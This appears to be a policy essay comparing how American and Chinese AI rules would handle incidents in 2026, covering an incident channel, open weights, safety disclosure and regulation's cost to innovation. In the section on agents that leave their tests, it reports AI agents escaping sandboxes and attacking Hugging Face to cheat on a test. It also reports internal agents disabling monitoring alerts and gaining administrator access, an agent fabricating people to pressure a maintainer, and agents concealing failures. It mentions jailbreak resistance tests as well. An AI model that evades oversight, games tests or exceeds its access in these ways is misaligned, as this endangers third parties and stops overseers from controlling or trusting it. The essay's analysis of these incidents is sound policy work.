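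The Chinese complaint reflects a real difficulty in the plan. Amodei hopes that widening the American lead over the next three to five years will make it easier to negotiate limits later. He suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as required tests before release and a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps moving on to a joint speed limit. But Beijing has little reason to wait while its bargaining position gets worse. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation, China would like it to remove export controls and other "containment measures". The second and third steps of Amodei's plan therefore work against each other. The timing is also awkward, because the disaster he fears could be possible within a year.

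Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agree that a bigger lead would give the United States more time and more leverage. They are less sure that pacing is worth its drawbacks. They would first define a threshold at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. The government would then encourage any company that passed it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would slow one kind of research without stopping the rest of the industry.

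### How large a lead would be enough

Qian got no clear answer in Washington about how large a lead would be enough. She argues that American anxiety draws on supposed Chinese advantages in talent, electricity, data, commercial use, open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks many of these claims are misleading and that most of the advantages would matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

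Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical, because China will always look strong in some area, and "get ahead first" can therefore become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. She does not show that the present lead is large enough for any particular pause. But it is fair to ask people who want a larger lead how long a slowdown they would accept and how fast they expect China to move. The calculation above then gives the lead required. For a twelve-month stop with China at its normal pace, that lead is a little over twelve months.

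Even that answer assumes that a lead in the best models is what matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

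### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had held one round of AI talks before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. ChinaFile describes it as a failure, partly because Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi revived the talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. In September, before Xi's visit to Washington, American negotiators proposed that each side notify the other of certain AI incidents affecting national security.

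Both governments announced the result after the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two presidents had agreed on Trump's name for the technology, but the Chinese text did not use it. The texts agree on the incident channel, apart from the name.

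The channel was apparently still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying, in a speech reported on 11 November, that the countries "are establishing" it. He also expected them to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint) reports that he planned to advance the dialogue during Trump's visit to Shenzhen.

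Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and their governments described the conversation differently. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Xinhua statement quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions, so it is unclear whether China considers them part of an agreement.

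It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The presidents discussed AI before the deadline, but by early December neither government appeared to have confirmed a separate session of the dialogue, where specialists could have worked on the details of the channel.

### What an incident channel would need

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory and disrupts a Chinese power company, and Chinese engineers trace the attack to American servers. The US government may have only hours to convince the Chinese government that nobody ordered the attack.

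The US government would first have to know about the escape. It cannot depend on the state reporting laws, because their shortest normal deadline is 72 hours and the reports go to state offices. The Super Intelligence Force has also asked for reports, but it cannot itself punish a laboratory that does not report. China has a similar gap, because its emergency guide covers public services and the disclosure duties that the NDRC described in November are not yet law.

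The governments would also have to define an incident. Zhao considers uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state groups the most practical subjects to start with. A narrow definition might cover only AI systems that cross a border or threaten critical infrastructure, which would exclude the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. A broader definition would let the governments warn each other earlier but require them to reveal more about their laboratories' failures. The official statements announcing the channel do not define an incident or specify which office would answer a call. That office would need technical staff on duty at all hours, with authority to contact laboratories and security services directly.

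A warning also has to be believable, because a government could launch an attack deliberately and blame a runaway agent. The sender could support its claim by sharing the agent's instructions, activity logs and network addresses, along with advice on how to stop it. None of this requires handing over model weights, although logs might reveal some of a laboratory's methods. The governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts for the first message and test the procedure with drills. Each side would also want a promise that the other would not use a prompt warning as grounds for sanctions. Without that promise, officials might delay a warning until they were sure the other side had noticed the agent.

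A notification system needs much less trust than a joint slowdown, because each government decides for itself what to report. To check that the other was keeping to a slowdown, each would need reliable information about training inside the other country's laboratories. The Institute for Progress, the American think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Embedded evaluators could check compliance within one country, but neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories.

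## What each system checks and what it misses

Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, and what they know depends mostly on their rules at home. American and Chinese rules have different purposes, so a model can face close scrutiny in one country and almost none in the other. The incidents of 2026 test both systems in practice, because we can usually work out which rule would have applied and what it would have required.

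### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Who must comply | What the check covers | Stage | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | A public service that could influence opinion | The provider | Training data and answers, mainly for prohibited content | Before launch, with duties afterwards | The provider, then regulators | Warning, correction order or suspension |
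| China's guidance on loss of control | None in law yet | Nobody yet | Deception, unauthorised access, resistance to instructions | Training to retirement | The developer, or an assessor it hires | None |
| China's draft export licences | Transfer of listed technology abroad | The exporter | The technology, its recipient and its purpose | Before export | The commerce ministry | Refusal of a licence, and penalties for exporting without one |
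| US federal review and accord | Hacking ability (review) or a signature (accord) | Companies that agree | Hacking ability, and the company's own controls | Before release (review), training and use (accord) | Federal agencies, and auditors the company hires | None directly, though the FTC can punish deception |
| The Fable 5 order | A flaw that officials considered dangerous | Anthropic | Foreign access to two models | After release | The Commerce Department | Criminal and civil penalties |
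| US state laws | More than 10^26 training operations, and for most duties $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | From the start of training | The developer, plus an auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $3 million per violation |
| Pacing proposal and US–China incident channel | A company's invitation, or an incident | Companies and governments that agree | Training and safety commitments, or the facts of an incident | Training, or after an incident | Embedded evaluators, or officials | None |

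A model that is good at hacking can pass the Chinese filing test. The American federal review might flag that model if the developer submitted it, but would not flag one that was poor at hacking and good at inciting racial hatred. The state laws cover more dangers than the federal review, including biological weapons, but they leave ordinary fraud and discrimination to other laws.

Chinese regulators mainly regulate AI services, while American states regulate developers. A Shanghai company that runs an unfiled open-weight model for the public usually has to file it, even if the company did none of the training. A San Francisco company that does the same has no duties under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. California does regulate a laboratory that trains a huge model and never offers it to anyone, but China's 2023 measures do not.

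Companies do most of the testing in both countries. The Chinese regulator sees the results before launch and can keep a service off the market. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its safety framework but cannot block a release in advance. Neither country has a strong independent tester that developers must let in. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. The American centre, CAISI, does test them, but developers can decline.

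Of the seven cases, only the Fable 5 order took a leading model off the market, and officials had no published standard for issuing it. Chinese regulators can also suspend a chatbot, but under rules published in advance.

### Misuse by outsiders

Chinese and American officials both fear that criminals will use AI to attack computers. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for this danger, shortly before the company published the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks. The best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the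 whole attack in one of ten attempts.

K3 was therefore well behind the leading American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full abilities, so the scores do not compare safeguards. The tests were also preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders.

If Moonshot offers K3 to the public in China, it has to file the service, but the filing test does not require questions about cyberattacks. American state laws would have required nothing of Moonshot even if it operated in California, because K3 apparently took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The federal review is voluntary and reportedly covers only closed models. No rule in either country clearly required Moonshot to strengthen K3's defences against hackers before publishing it. By contrast, Anthropic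 had to withdraw Fable 5 over a flaw in its safeguards, which were much stronger than K3's.

Filing does not seem to have solved the problem for chatbots either. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how researchers at the China Media Project easily got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make explosives, drugs and anthrax. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried a single such prompt on its models. The test was informal and covered only a few models. The researchers also tested DeepSeek in English, so a filing test with Chinese questions might have produced different results. But the test supports the argument that heavy regulation can leave a basic safety problem unsolved.

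### Agents that leave their tests

The most serious known incident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals for the test, according to its statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

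The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, which lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling this a loss of human control. She argues that people gave the agents the task they were pursuing, along with faulty incentives and access. Her argument is a useful correction to talk of rebellious machines, but the incident is no less important for regulation, because OpenAI was responsible for monitoring and containing the agents whatever the reason for their behavior.

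OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, though not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. In September, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. If both accounts describe the same intrusion, the public heard of it about three months later. The American state laws would not normally have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, because companies send their incident reports to state offices.

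SB 53 was already in force in July, so OpenAI had to follow its published safety framework. But the law defines an incident narrowly, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under two older laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from its alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count the violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing would probably matter more than the penalties.

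An OpenAI spokesman responded that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI has proposed closing part of the gap in SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That closely describes the attack on Hugging Face. The proposal would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so its motive may not be purely public-spirited, but it is good evidence that the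 present law does not clearly require such monitoring.

The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. Rather than wait for new legislation, they ask AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties would verify (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

A Chinese laboratory that had the same accident would have faced even fewer AI-specific rules, because the filing rules exempt unreleased models and the guidance on loss of control is not binding. China's general cybersecurity and computer crime laws would still have applied to the break-in.

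In August the American company Frontier Security announced that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had also got out of a sandbox, although it did not go on to attack anyone. Frontier ran the test itself with free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, Insurance Journal (2026) reports, though some accounts give the impression that the escape happened at the institute. The institute said that it was not involved, that its software had no inherent vulnerability and that the problem came from how Frontier had configured it. It also complained that Frontier had offered no evidence. The evidence for this escape is therefore much weaker than the evidence about Hugging Face.

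The institute also had an incident that month, while testing the hacking ability of American models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer. The institute knew of no real-world harm. Independent government testers can check a company's claims, but they need reliable containment as much as the company does.

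### Models used only inside a company

Agents can also escape supervision while doing everyday work for their developer. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The California complaint alleges that agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's critical systems. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

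SB 53 deals with this danger more directly than any other binding rule in the seven cases. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

SB 53's protection depends on what the company knows. If AI agents disable the monitoring system, their developer may honestly report that it has found nothing. The state receives a summary of the company's risk assessments but not the activity logs, and the law does not give it a resident inspector who could look for missing records. Neither the September accord, whose auditors report to company boards, nor the federal review, which comes shortly before release, solves this problem.

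China's binding AI rules contain no equivalent duty. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what might happen if a Chinese laboratory built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. The company might release it, offer it first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries, so that outsiders heard only rumours. In the last two scenarios, the government would know about the model and could restrict it informally. That could prevent some accidents, but a ministry that wanted to use the model's hacking abilities would not be an independent judge of its safety.

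### Open weights after release

In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese open-weight models, according to Stanford research described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Most of these modifications are presumably harmless, such as adapting a model to another language, but the same methods can remove a model's safeguards.

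The danger grows with the ability of the models people can download. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during the year. Willison (2026) quotes a passage about tests that Anthropic's security researchers ran in September on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The model performed below Mythos Preview, but it succeeded at some attacks at which both its predecessor and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours tests for powerful open-weight models, so independent replication would be valuable.

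Suppose someone outside China downloads GLM-5.3, removes its safeguards and gives the modified model to a criminal group. China's filing rules would not apply, because nobody is offering a service to the public in China. The draft export rules might have required Z.ai to get a licence before publishing the weights, but the ministry has promised to make such licences automatic. The person who modified the model would have no duties under SB 53, because removing safeguards takes far less than 10^26 operations. Hacking laws would apply to the criminals once they attacked someone.

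SB 53 would apply to an American developer that published a model above the compute threshold, but it does not specifically require the developer to test what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. That test matters most for open weights, because a criminal would use a version without the original safeguards. The danger is also described in Chinese guidance, but China's filing test examines the service that the provider offers.

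Checks before publication can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, The Straits Times reports. A rule that kept such models private would have deprived Hugging Face of that tool. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. That argument makes sense for the fear that data will reach China, since an American company can run a Chinese model on its own machines, but it doesn't help when the attacker operates the server.

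### Published safety tests

Outsiders can judge a developer's testing only from what it publishes, and Chinese developers publish very little. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research company, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had results available by launch.

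Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date and licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive finding on subjects such as harmful answers, privacy or dangerous abilities. They did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

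SemiAnalysis also did not count a result for one model toward its other sizes or versions, so the percentage depends on how companies name and divide their releases. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published safety tests only for the largest, SemiAnalysis would record results for one release in ten, while someone counting whole model families would record one out of one. SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

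SemiAnalysis's count does not measure how much testing companies do in private. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and companies that file a public service have to assess it whether or not they publish the results. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major models, but there is no matching figure for the United States, so the count cannot be used to compare how often companies in the two countries publish.

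SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This narrower finding is more useful because it does not depend on counting small variants. China's filing test mostly leaves out the same three risks, so outsiders can learn little about them from either the test or the companies' publications.

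CAICT, the Chinese state research institute, could supply some of the missing evidence. According to the newsletter ChinAI, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register models for safety evaluations in June and July 2026 and would then issue certificates and publish results. Registration is voluntary, so the results could still omit the models that most need testing.

### Comparing American and Chinese models

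Independent tests of the models avoid the problem of unpublished results, although they have limits too. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that their concerns and results closely resembled those of Western researchers. This suggests that experts in the two countries could agree on what to test, even where their governments disagree about what to regulate.

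Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, tested how well models resisted prompts designed to get around their safeguards. The results in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* vary more among Chinese models than between the best models of each country:

| Model | Attempts resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude (US) | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (China) | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 (US) | 97% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 87% |
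| Qwen 3 VL 32B (China) | 84% |
| Kimi K2 (China) | 42% |
| QwQ-32B (China) | 32% |

MiniMax's score shows that a Chinese developer can build strong safeguards, but Kimi K2's shows that China's rules do not ensure that every developer does. A score of 100% means only that a model resisted the prompts in this test. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, and resistance to misuse does not show whether an agent would stay inside a sandbox.

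Progress in preventing misuse may not carry over to preventing loss of control. Concordia AI (2026), which independently monitors frontier models, concluded from its first-quarter results that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese regulators have concentrated on the content of models' responses to users, and the Fable 5 order also concerned misuse.

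Known incidents are a poor basis for comparing the two countries, because American companies disclose more of their failures and, as Scott Singer has warned, incidents in China may go unreported. Chinese AI agents have deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests, according to a Reuters report mentioned by The Indian Express, so there is little reason to assume the problem is limited to American systems.

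American disclosure is not entirely voluntary, though, because victims, courts and state officials also add to what the public knows. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause. A group of 15 states has since demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta's office says OpenAI has still not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A Chinese laboratory could not easily hide an attack on a foreign company if the company traced the attack to its source, but an escape that harmed nobody outside the laboratory might never become public in either country.

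## What regulation has cost in innovation

Lawmakers in both countries could close many of these gaps with stricter rules. The usual objection in Washington is that regulation would let China take the lead, and President Trump gave that reason for cancelling the first version of his June order. China's record is a useful test of this objection because China regulated AI earlier and more heavily than the United States.

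### China's progress under heavy rules

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that China's best models were far behind American ones when its rules on generative AI took effect in mid-2023. The rules seemed likely to widen the gap, since they required Chinese companies to vet their training data and test their models before launching a chatbot. Within two years, however, Chinese companies were producing models that could compete with American ones and were more efficient. When DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to 80,000 Hours. Sheehan concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete, and adds that the American proposals under serious consideration would burden companies far less than the Chinese rules do.

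China has made rapid progress in AI under heavy rules, so such rules do not make fast progress impossible, but they may still have slowed it. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by seven months and would have trailed by five without the rules. The rules would then have set China back two months, even though its progress was still rapid. Nor does China's record show that the rules helped. Sheehan accepts that they initially delayed the launch of Chinese models and did not cause China to catch up. He thinks policy matters much less than capital, researchers and computing power.

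The lesson from China may not fully apply to the United States either. Chinese companies were following American ones, so they could make up some of the time they lost to paperwork by copying proven methods, which the leading companies can't do. The effect of regulation also depends on the type of rule. A Chinese company can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to launch the last one, but a limit on training would slow the research itself.

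### Percentages and months

How far China has caught up depends on the measure. Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026. The lead has switched between the two countries several times since early 2025, according to MeriTalk's report on the same index. But Epoch AI, using its own index of capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

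Some estimates express the gap as a percentage of a score, including figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and from the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Others express it in months, including Epoch's estimate, two evaluations by the American testing centre CAISI, and Dan Wang's estimate in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

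| Estimate | Date | How far behind China was |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| CAISI, testing DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 release | About 6 months overall and 4 months in hacking |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |
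| Dan Wang | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Suppose the leading model has a rating of 1,500. A gap of 2.7% is then about 40 points, and the standard formula for such ratings gives the leader's chance of winning a vote:

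1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the leader would still win 56% of the votes, but the same 40-point gap would become 8%. The percentage therefore depends on where the scale starts. The votes also show which answers people like, and the model people like best may not be the one that can finish a hard task. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) sets Stanford's figure beside gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but it can't be subtracted from them because they come from different measures.

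CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The gap of 460 points means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI also found an older American model at DeepSeek's level, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

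The measured gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model depends heavily on the test. Both scored 96% in one mathematics contest, because the problems had become too easy to separate them. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model scored 44%.

To convert a score gap into months, one also needs to know how fast the leader is improving:

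lag in years = score gap ÷ points the leader gains per year

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. At that pace, a gap of seven points equals six months of progress. At six points a year, the pace of models without this training, it would equal 14 months. If American progress slowed by half, China could halve the gap in points and still be just as many months behind.

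Even this conversion from points to months is approximate, because models improve in jumps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models in 2026 were on average eight points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, that is about seven months, but Epoch measured an average lag of only four months. Epoch compared open and closed models, not Chinese and American ones, but the same problem arises in both comparisons. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the Chinese and American scores and measure the distance between them.

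Developers' own results tend to show smaller gaps. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. This may be partly because many laboratories buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind, a practice that Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls an industry standard. CAISI is not neutral either. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. But CAISI committed to its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and Epoch's average is close to CAISI's estimate.

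The true gap may be wider than either estimate. Epoch counts from public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The gap also seems to have grown since the summer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points below Claude Opus 5. By November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, which explains why the Chinese score fell, so only part of the gap's growth reflects better American models.

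Customers may hardly notice the gap on ordinary work. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most produced one that worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.35 with OpenAI's economy model and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Low prices were therefore not limited to Chinese models.

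Sheehan's statement that China has "largely caught up" is therefore more accurate about scores than about the time lag. Chinese companies have stayed roughly six to nine months behind a fast-moving frontier, which is impressive under heavy regulation.

### Why Chinese models have stayed close

Talent is one explanation. Sheehan writes that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country. But many of them work for its competitors. Qian reports that Chinese researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.

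Private investment in AI is also far larger in the United States, at $285.9 billion in 2025 compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That year, 1,953 new AI companies received funding in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, Fortune (2026) reports. This gap does not show how much Chinese regulation has reduced investment, because the figures leave out much of the state's money, which flows through government guidance funds, and because other Chinese policies also discourage private investors. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that investors can rarely tell how long a subsidy will last, which makes capital more expensive, and that companies competing for subsidies drive down one another's profits.

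Estimates of the American advantage over China in computing power range from about five to 16 times. The lowest comes from an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. Wang puts the national advantage at about seven times. The highest estimate, from the Institute for Progress, compares only the leading laboratories and includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

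According to ChinaTalk, the institute also estimates that this 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that by distilling American models. That leaves 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average of seven.

These estimates are far from exact, but taken at face value they leave only about half a month of the gap for all other causes, including Chinese regulation. Adding ChinaTalk's two extra months for unreleased models raises the unexplained part to 2.5 months, and other factors could raise or lower it. Still, the calculation suggests that chips and copying affect the gap much more than filing rules do.

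Some of the evidence on distillation comes from the companies that complain about it. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers from its models. ChinaTalk attributes about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, concludes from Chinese technical papers that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described to be "very mixed".

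Chinese companies could learn a lot from American ones even without distillation. Researchers change jobs, talk to one another and read published papers. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible can also persuade competitors to put more effort into it, and several laboratories quickly followed OpenAI's first reasoning models with their own. Chinese companies can also learn from one another's open-weight releases.

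American chip controls are the clearest example of regulation slowing AI development, although the slowdown is deliberate and takes place in China. The Commerce Department recently made it harder for data centres elsewhere in Asia to rent restricted chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai has delayed releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chips are not yet a good substitute. Huawei's next processor will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

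Beijing makes the shortage worse by restricting purchases of Nvidia chips so that Chinese companies will buy domestic ones. Wang expects domestic chips to take at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. If he is right, China's industrial policy may be slowing its laboratories more than its safety and censorship rules do.

### Delays and companies that gave up

The best direct evidence that regulation has slowed innovation still comes from the early period of China's filing system, when companies faced long waits and some left generative AI. Sheehan does not say how many left. Even the average wait of two months that Beijing's city government now reports could be too long for a startup that is running out of money.

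During a two-month wait, a laboratory loses revenue and feedback from users, but it can continue to train models, sell to customers abroad and publish its weights, so its research does not fall two months behind. The companies that left generative AI are harder to assess because nobody can observe the models they would have built. Some may have built useful tools for factories, an area the Chinese government particularly wants to develop. Others might have become serious competitors to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

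Release dates alone cannot measure how much regulation delays AI models, because companies also delay them for other reasons. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 over concerns about hacking, and its later delays reportedly came from a lack of chips. A better study would compare products covered by the filing rule to similar products that were exempt, before and after the rule took effect in August 2023. If launches slowed only among the covered products, the rule would be the likely cause.

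A similar study would be difficult in the United States because few companies train models above the state laws' threshold. There has also been little time to observe the laws' effects, since only California's was in force in 2026. Sheehan's argument can be applied to California, because American companies released several stronger models during the law's first year. It has the same weakness there, since nobody knows what the companies would have released without the law.

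The clearest American delays came from federal officials acting without detailed rules. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for nearly two weeks. By contrast, none of the three state laws requires approval before a developer releases a model.

The Chinese government's unpredictable use of power may also have held back innovation more than its written AI rules have. Wang argues that the crackdown since 2020 on Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and other technology entrepreneurs has intimidated the people who run China's AI companies. He notes that the United States has a dozen companies worth more than $1 trillion and China has none. Many things besides politics affect a company's value, but founders have good reason to take fewer risks if they think the state might punish them for succeeding.

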